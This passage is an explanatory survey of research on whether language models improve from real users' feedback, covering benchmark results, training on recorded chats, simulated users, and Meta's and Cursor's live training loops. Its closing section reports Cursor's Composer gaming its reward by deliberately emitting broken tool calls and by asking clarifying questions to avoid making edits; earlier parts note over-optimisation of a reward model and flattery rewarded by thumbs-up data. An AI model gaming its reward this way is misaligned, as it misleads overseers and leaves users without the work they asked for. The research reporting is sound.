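Newer models still fell short a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

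An overall score can hide large differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 and scored 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Results also depend on which tasks are tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but finds it bad at software engineering. Epoch's first round had only 11 tasks, so its results apply to work at Epoch and may not hold elsewhere.

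Sutskever gave Patel a possible reason why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Teams want good scores on release day, so they design training tasks that resemble the tests, and the models don't generalise well enough for the gains to carry over to ordinary work. If he is right, developers need to see their models do real work to know how good they are, which supports part of Reed's argument. But Epoch found these faults using its own staff and tasks. And since Anthropic and OpenAI both have enormous numbers of users, we can't learn from their models' failures what a laboratory without users would lack.

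Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index in October 2025 and reported that the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

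| Agent | Projects done at least as well as by a professional | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent simulated some of the feedback a customer would give, acting as a demanding client and sending work back for revision, which improved the results.

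The index measures whether an agent can do a project when given a brief and some files, with no chance to get to know the client. A score of 41.3% therefore shows that much paid work doesn't require learning on the job. It is weaker evidence about the work Patel has in mind, because a freelance brief usually contains what an outsider needs to know, while a salaried job often depends on things nobody has written down.

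Other researchers have tried to recreate more of that setting. A benchmark called AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take weeks, along with thousands of emails, Slack messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. A lab can evidently build a difficult simulation of office work without selling a product to businesses, though models that succeed in the simulation might not succeed in a real office.

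The cause of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is also unclear. During that year, Anthropic was serving customers, training its models on tasks created for that purpose and using them internally. Any of these could have contributed, and the scores don't measure their separate effects.

Researchers could test whether learning on the job matters by having a model do twenty projects for one client, with comments on each, and then work for a new client in a different line of work. If the model's last project for the first client were better than its first, it would have learned on the job. If it also did better for the new client than an identical model without that experience, the experience would have added to its general capability. Researchers could then repeat the test with comments from paid evaluators instead of customers to see whether the work had to be commercial.

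## Experiments that train models on recorded user conversations

A simpler test of transfer is to train a model on recorded chatbot conversations and see whether it improves at unrelated tasks. The best experiments also train a second model on the same requests without the users' reactions, because extra practice on the requests may itself improve a model. The experiments below train assistants with at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The leading commercial models are much larger and may learn differently from the same data.

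### Chatbot Arena and a knowledge test

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a widely followed ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a developer could gain by training on data from the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the ranking.

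The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and changed only the mixture of data. Arena data made up none of the first mixture, 30% of the second and 70% of the third. The rest came from a private collection of examples covering instruction following, mathematics, coding and various languages. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site's users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On ArenaHard, an AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

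| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena-style requests. In a sample that Cohere received from the site, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

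In an objection to the experiment, the site's operators point out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of requests with an AI judge and no human labels, so a gain there does not show that a model would improve as much with the site's voters. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with the Arena's human ranking, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on requests of this kind. The objection does not affect the MMLU scores, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

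The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear. All three copies trained on the same number of examples, so each Arena example replaced one from the private collection. The experiment therefore compares Arena data with carefully chosen training data, and the two worked about equally well for MMLU. MMLU also tests facts that a model learns mostly during pretraining, and a short round of post-training may not add many, whatever the data.

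### Learning from the user's next message

A vote shows which answer someone preferred but not what was wrong with the other one. In conversation, people often explain the problem in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way for a model to learn from that message without a reward model, human labels or a stronger model to write corrections.

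Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. The method has four steps:

1. Record the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer when it had seen only x.
2. Add o to the prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and calculate the probability that the same model now gives to each token of the same answer.
3. Compare the two probabilities for every token.
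4. Train the model, without o in its prompt, to make tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The comparison in the third step is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, h_i) / π(y_i | x, h_i) ]

where y_i is the answer's ith token, h_i is the part of the answer before it, and π is the probability the model gives to the token after reading what stands to the right of the bar. A positive A_i strengthens the token and a negative one weakens it.

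In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% at first and 3% after reading the complaint. Then A is log(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3, and training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rose from 90% to 95%, its A is about 0.05, so the model learns to keep "YES" and stop there.

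If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing. The paper shows this with a user who receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4.

The method depends on the model understanding the user's complaint. It mostly teaches the model to do without being told what it can already do when told. A message can also contain information the model didn't have, such as the error that appeared when the user ran its code, so the model might learn something new.

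Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Other researchers had already filtered the conversations for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. The table gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers, IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, the hard prompts from ArenaHard cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

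| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

All four models became better at chatting and following instructions. Their MMLU-Pro scores changed little, from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.8. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse at the hard prompts. Only Qwen3-8B made clear gains in mathematics and coding. When the researchers trained it on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, those gains disappeared and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

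Training on this data without making the model worse is still an achievement. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the recorded answers, many of which came from older and weaker models, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1 to 51.2 and its AlpacaEval score halved. They think their method works best when a model can interpret follow-up messages reliably. If so, larger models might gain more than these did.

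### A gain in reasoning, from users who did not exist

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain outside chat. Training Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics raised its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of the benchmarks test mathematics, but the training also improved the model's performance in other subjects. Its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.1% on GPQA, a test of advanced science, and from 44.9% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro.

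However, the users in these conversations were simulated. The researchers knew of no open dataset of real people correcting a model's complex reasoning, so they simulated such corrections using PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step of model-written solutions as right or wrong. They picked 10,000 flawed solutions and added comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". They then had the model revise each solution and trained it to prefer the revision to the original.

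The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn something general from being shown where it went wrong. But annotators found the mistakes, so a developer can get this kind of feedback without a product. Real users might often be unable to provide it, since someone who asks for help with an olympiad problem may not be able to find the faulty step. The reasoning results also lack a comparison with a model that revised the same solutions without comments, so some of the gain may have come from additional practice in mathematics.

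Jin and colleagues made that comparison for ordinary chat, using real WildChat messages. They trained one model on answers rewritten using the user's complaint, and another on answers written without the complaint or the original answer.

| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Test on held-out WildChat requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
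| Rewrites with the complaint | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |

Nearly all the improvement on the two standard benchmarks came without the users' complaints, which added 0.5 and 1.2 points. The complaints added 5.7 points on the WildChat test, where an AI judge used each user's earlier conversations to estimate how that user would rate an answer. The complaints mainly helped the model suit people like those who made them.

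The users' requests may have been more useful than their complaints, since both models were trained on real requests. But developers can get requests in other ways, such as paying people to write them. Jin and colleagues also relied on existing reward models to filter out bad examples. Without that filtering, the average gain on the standard benchmarks fell from 17.7 points to 3.3.

### When complaints make training worse

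Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that complaints helped with short questions and hurt with long ones. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrite answers that users had complained about, both from the request alone and with the complaint in view. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. They did this separately with WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from Chatbot Arena, which made four comparisons.

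On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, training on rewrites that used the complaint gave better results than training on rewrites from the request alone in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex, it gave worse results in all four. For Mistral trained on WildChat, the WildBench score was 51.7 with rewrites from the request alone and 31.8 with rewrites that used the complaint. Both scores were far above the untrained model's −19.0, because imitating GPT-4o-mini helped a lot in both cases.

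Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write long, precise requests want a model to do what they asked. But a model that learns from complaints also learns to guess at unstated wishes. If a user asks for a graph and then asks the model to label the vertical axis, adding the label unprompted next time is probably an improvement. But a model that has learned many such habits may add things that a user left out of a careful request on purpose.

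### Why the signal is weak

Most people don't tell a chatbot how well it did. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. The model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. A new request could mean that the previous answer was perfect or that the user had given up on it.

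The amount of feedback researchers find also depends on what they count as feedback. According to Jin and colleagues' figures for WildChat, about 36% of follow-up messages retry a request with some feedback. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. All three groups agree that praise is rare.

The little praise that users give can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, and ratings can also teach a model to flatter. Complaints can mislead too, because some users object when a model rightly refuses to help. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels of this kind in a dataset of 186,000, or about 0.3%. In tests, their smaller reward model then preferred a justified refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But the corrections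 also made it more cautious about harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice. Its accuracy on these was 72.0%, compared with 97.0% without the corrections.

A single message can also call for several lessons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give the example of a user who corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. The correction should change the answer for everyone. The analogy is a matter of taste and suits only some occasions, and the poem request has nothing to do with the quality of the previous answer. A model that treats the message as one lesson may start using kitchen analogies where they don't belong. Li and colleagues therefore split each message into parts and train one component on the corrections and another on the optional refinements.

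Feedback from real users, if cleaned enough, can improve a model's skills beyond conversation. Peng and colleagues used their larger reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts from another source. The model's score rose from 55.7 to 63.5 on ArenaHard and from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It also gained two points on MATH-500, or ten more problems solved, and 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro.

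This is the best evidence among these experiments that real users' reactions can improve unrelated skills, because feedback from general chat improved performance in mathematics. But a conventional reward model, based on annotators' choices, produced some of the same benefits. It raised GSM8K accuracy to 86.7% and did better on MMLU-Pro, with 50.3% against 48.9%.

### What users notice and AI judges miss

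Most of the chat benchmarks above use an AI judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that AI judges often overlook the faults that users point out, and that earlier experiments therefore underestimated the value of feedback. The researchers asked two models to improve 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's comment and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%.

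The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had resolved the problem, and asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It chose the revision that resolved the problem in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash, which is worse than chance, and in 54% for Qwen3-8B.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The experiment counted a revision as a success if it addressed the comment, and a model that has read the comment will naturally do that more often. Another AI judge also decided which revisions addressed the comment, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Their agreement score was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

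The researchers also ran a cleaner version in which they inserted errors into good answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect. In this version, the AI judge's agreement with people was 0.81. Comments still helped, raising the rate of successful repair from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.

This version also included a test of whether models miss the same errors when judging answers as when writing them. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it needed a comment to do so. A developer that replaces human raters with a model like the one it is training may therefore miss many of that model's faults.

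However, the comments in this version came from the AI model that had inserted the errors. They were useful because they drew on knowledge of what was wrong, which a paid expert could also get by checking the answer. The researchers did not train any model on the feedback, so their results show that comments help repair an answer, not that they produce lasting general improvement. The researchers also had to discard about half of the real comments because they wouldn't apply to other people asking the same thing. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not correcting a mistake.

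### Simulated users

A developer short of real users can have one model play the user while another learns to help. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant trained this way works well with real people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, with AI judges scoring each conversation, and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with.

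Simulated users are usually models instructed to act like people. They tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, whereas real people are often confusing and skip steps. Suh and colleagues compared a role-playing model of this kind with a simulator they had trained on the users' messages in WildChat. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the WildChat simulator won 58%.

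Assistants did not clearly improve on WildBench when the researchers replaced a 14-billion-parameter role-player with a 32-billion-parameter one. Increasing the size of the simulator trained on real messages did help. Assistants trained with its 7-billion-parameter version beat the original assistant 67.9% of the time, and those trained with the 32-billion-parameter version did so 75.0% of the time.

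Simulation can therefore partly replace live users, but in this experiment it worked with real people only when the simulator had learned from recorded conversations with real users. Suh and colleagues took the recordings from a public dataset, so a developer doesn't need its own chatbot service to get them. However, the dataset can't show how people behave with newer and much more capable models.

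Realistic practice also helped more with some kinds of work than others. The assistant trained with the better simulator met about 13 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the role-player, and about 10 points more in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues conclude that the training changed how the assistant dealt with people and had little effect on its ability to solve problems. Their AI judges rewarded good conversation, so a different reward might have produced a different result.

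### A model that learns every night

A model that learned on the job would train on its experience repeatedly, and a mistake in one round could affect all the later ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp of Kasetsart University in Thailand simulated this for periods of two weeks to a year. He ran 127 "lives", each following one small model through a daily routine. During the day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp tracked the model's progress with regular exams on tasks it never practised.

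Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model had to find and buy what a customer described. Models started with an exam score of about 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week, and it was still 61 at the end of a year-long life. When the model judged its own work using the user's words, its score rose at first and then fell. Five such lives averaged 52 around the sixth day, 15 after two weeks and 5 after a year.

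Kongsilp tried to prevent the decline by having a separate, fixed model judge each attempt from the user's reaction. An early version of this judge gave full marks to some failed attempts because the user was polite. In one case, a shopper who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after the first night, when the model had trained on one to three such failures.

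A later version ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the scores of lives with a perfect judge. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 in the lives with a perfect judge. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

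Across 97 two-week lives, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the lives by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Among 20 lives with a separate judge, seven models learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one never learned anything.

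Even in the successful lives, the models mostly learned to press the button that buys the product. At the start, they completed a purchase in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the others. After two weeks with the perfect judge, they completed a purchase in 99%. But their purchases matched the customers' requests no better than before, with an average score of 63 compared with 67 at the start.

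Kongsilp then moved to τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Customers often thanked the model sincerely after it had made the wrong change or none at all. The judge identified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 23% to 4%.

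Customers' reactions to an application therefore provide poor training feedback when the customers can't check the work, as often happens with legal advice. A developer can add its own checks, such as inspecting the database, but then the useful information comes from the check rather than from the customer's reaction.

The same benchmark also tested transfer, because the exam included telecom support, which the models never practised. With the perfect judge, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline bookings, where the models succeeded most often. Training on these genuine successes raised the larger model's score on airline tasks from 28% to 35% but lowered its score on telecom from 32% to 10%. The experiment had only three lives for each model size and 40 telecom tasks, and Kongsilp did not test the obvious remedy of balancing the lessons across skills. Models this small may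 also lose old skills more easily than large ones.

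## Live product tests in companion chat and coding

The experiments on recorded conversations used small models and mostly old chats. Meta has trained a far larger model on current use of its companion characters, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained coding models in a similar way. Each company then ran A/B tests to see whether customers behaved differently with the new version. Meta wanted people to chat more, and Cursor wanted programmers to keep more of the code its models wrote.

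### How Meta trains its companion characters

People can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Meta produced 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after it. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the cycle that Meta repeated after the launch:

1. **Sampling.** Meta filters logged chats for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter.
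2. **Annotation.** Paid annotators read these chats or hold their own with the characters. They pick the more engaging of two replies, mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. **Reward models.** Meta trains a preference model on the annotators' choices. It also trains smaller models to predict what users will do, such as give a thumbs up.
4. **Training.** Several candidate replies to each message go to the reward model. If the best one scores high enough, it becomes an example for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate. Reinforcement learning against the preference model follows.
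5. **A/B test.** For a week, typically 10% of traffic goes to the new version and another 10% to the current one.
6. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one, and its chats supply the next sample.

Meta can't train on engagement directly because nobody can calculate how a small change to one of the model's billions of parameters would affect whether people come back the next day. Instead, Meta trains the model to score higher on reward models, then uses the A/B test to check whether higher scores increased engagement.

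Meta measures engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user chats with a character. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who chat at all. If the average user of the current version chats one day a week, an 8.8% gain in breadth would add about one day every 11 weeks. If those who chat send 50 messages each, a 19.4% gain in depth would raise that to about 60.

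### What the companion tests found

The table shows how much each post-launch version changed engagement, along with its win rates. A win rate is how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's. Meta calculated one rate on chats with the public and another on chats with its internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public chats | Win rate, internal chats |
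|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions raised engagement, but the exception was version 8 for breadth and version 12 for depth. Version 8's small loss was well within the margin of error, while version 12's was just outside it.

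Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 added pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and may account for all of Version 9's gain in breadth. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, and Meta calls this the main driver of engagement in that release. A company could add either feature without learning anything from its users' chats.

Version 12 failed because Meta trained it too heavily to score well on the reward model, which pushed it towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. It won 70.7% of comparisons on public chats, more than any other version, but only 43.7% on internal chats, so by that measure it was worse than its predecessor. Users sent fewer messages, consistent with the internal result.

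Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, but two of its biggest successes, versions 11 and 14, reached 66.5% and 68.1%. The gap between each version's two win rates was a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version.

### Who supplied the judgement

Users reveal a lot about what they like when they give thumbs up or down, send hearts, write comments, or keep chatting. Meta trained models to predict five such signals and found two of them reliable enough to use, a thumbs up and whether the user replied within ten minutes. It used these only to help choose example replies. The main reward came from the paid annotators, because the signals from users were still noisy after heavy filtering.

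The noise also had patterns that a model could learn in training. Users tended to skip the thumbs up when a character asked a useful question and give it later, when they got a concrete answer. A model trained on thumbs would learn to give long answers and ask fewer questions. Users also gave thumbs up as they said good night, when compliments are common, which rewards the kind of flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o. The ratio of praise to complaint differed between romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a reward model could predict the rating from the topic rather than the quality of the reply.

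Annotators are also an imperfect standard, because people disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair of replies. A reward model trained on their choices matched them 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed, up from 67% before training. On pairs labelled by a single annotator, agreement stayed close to 60%.

The public's chats were still useful as situations for the model to practise on. In one A/B test, Meta compared two copies of a model trained by reinforcement learning, one on chats with the latest version and the other on chats with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer chats had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is good evidence that on-policy data helps a companion product. It also fits Jin and colleagues' finding that a model can learn more from users' requests than from their complaints.

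Live traffic also revealed faults. Some users in India wrote in Hindi and received replies in English. Meta collected examples from the product and found that its reward model was biased towards English. After Meta made corrections, failures on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Hindi-speaking testers could have found the same problem, but Meta would have had to think of hiring them.

Annotators' labels from one month were of limited use to the reward model in the next. A preference model trained on data up to late September 2024 chose correctly on 72.5% of that batch's pairs, but on only 57.2% of those collected in October, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October data raised its accuracy on them to 72.1%. The chats, the features and the model's replies were all changing, so Meta had to keep collecting labels to keep the preference model accurate even within a single product.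 Since what it learned transferred so weakly from September's companion chats to October's, it is unlikely to transfer to law or physics.

Meta made much of the progress before the public launch, using internal testers and annotators. In side-by-side tests, human raters preferred the character model to OpenAI's GPT-4o 37.4% of the time for version 3 and 46.2% for version 7. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7, and then to 5.8% in the first version after launch.

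### The effect on mathematics, coding and knowledge

Meta also tested its character models on standard benchmarks. The table compares the Llama model that Meta names as the starting point with version 7 (the last before launch) and version 14 (from February 2025).

| Benchmark | Llama, 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
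| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

Version 7 scored lower than Llama on every one of these tests, with the largest losses in competition mathematics and on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. This shows that training a model for engagement can lower its performance on such tests, regardless of who supplies the feedback. Because version 7 came before the public launch, its scores don't measure the effect of public traffic, so people who doubt that applications lead to AGI can't cite them as proof that companion chat makes a model less capable.

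Even that loss is uncertain. Version 7 dates from 22 July 2024, one day before Meta released Llama 3.1. If Meta built it on an earlier Llama, part of the gap comes from the weaker starting point. Scores had also been rising before launch. MATH rose from 35.4 in version 2 to 50.5 in version 7, so repeated rounds of engagement training did not steadily lower math performance.

The later scores are more relevant to live use, because version 14 came after six public releases. By then, the knowledge score had recovered to slightly above Llama's level, and the MATH score had regained almost half of what it had lost. The MBPP score had fallen further, although it had swung between about 55 and 70 from version to version and never came near 86. Meta mixes Llama's general training examples into each round to protect these scores, so the recovery may have nothing to do with users, and there is no version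 14 trained without public chats for comparison.

Meta's record shows that a model can make large gains in an application without matching gains elsewhere. Versions 11, 13 and 14 each raised depth by more than 10%. From version 10 to version 14, scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed by less than a point, MATH rose by 1.6 points and GPQA fell by 1.8.

### How Cursor learns from programmers

The first model Cursor trained on live use was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company learns immediately from many of these requests whether the programmer accepted the suggestion.

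A simple version of the reward works as follows. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should make it. At 10%, the average is −0.15, so the model should stay silent. Training on this reward teaches the model to suggest an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

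The method requires on-policy data because it estimates how the current model's choices affect the reward. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, or 303. The number of accepted suggestions would hardly change, but rejected ones would fall from 700 to 487. On these figures, Tab mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would reject. That helps programmers concentrate, but it doesn't mean that the model can solve harder problems.

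Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger jobs: it reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop for it. Cursor records how users respond to the current version and turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards. It uses these to adjust the model's weights, checks the new version for any decline with its own tests, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

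In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, training on live use had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If the first figure is a relative change, users who used to keep 60 of every 100 edits would now keep about 61. Cursor gives no margins of error or number of users, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are. The model also became faster, which may have led some users to complain less.

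These gains built on a model that Cursor had trained mainly in simulation. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from Composer 1 and used more computing power for it than for training the underlying model. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments are the main way to train such models and have worked very well. They turn to live use because the programmer, who may give vague instructions or change direction halfway through, is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer.

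### How Composer gamed its reward

A model trained by reinforcement learning will raise its reward in any way that works, including ways its developers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from live training.

Composer calls tools to do things such as open a file. It sometimes wrote these calls in an invalid form, and Cursor at first threw those examples out of the training data. Composer then learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, attempting the task earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because Cursor discards it. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

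The other case was harder to notice. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear, so each conversation might look reasonable by itself. But nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff saw the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

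Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to game its reward but makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the score reveals the cheating. Real users need their software to work and notice when it doesn't, so the researchers write that each attempt at gaming "essentially becomes a bug report".

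The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as its proponents say themselves. In both of their cases it didn't. The reward ignored broken calls and did not penalize missing edits, so users' reactions did not correct the model. Staff caught the problem with clarifying questions by tracking how often the model edited code, which a developer can also track in a simulation.

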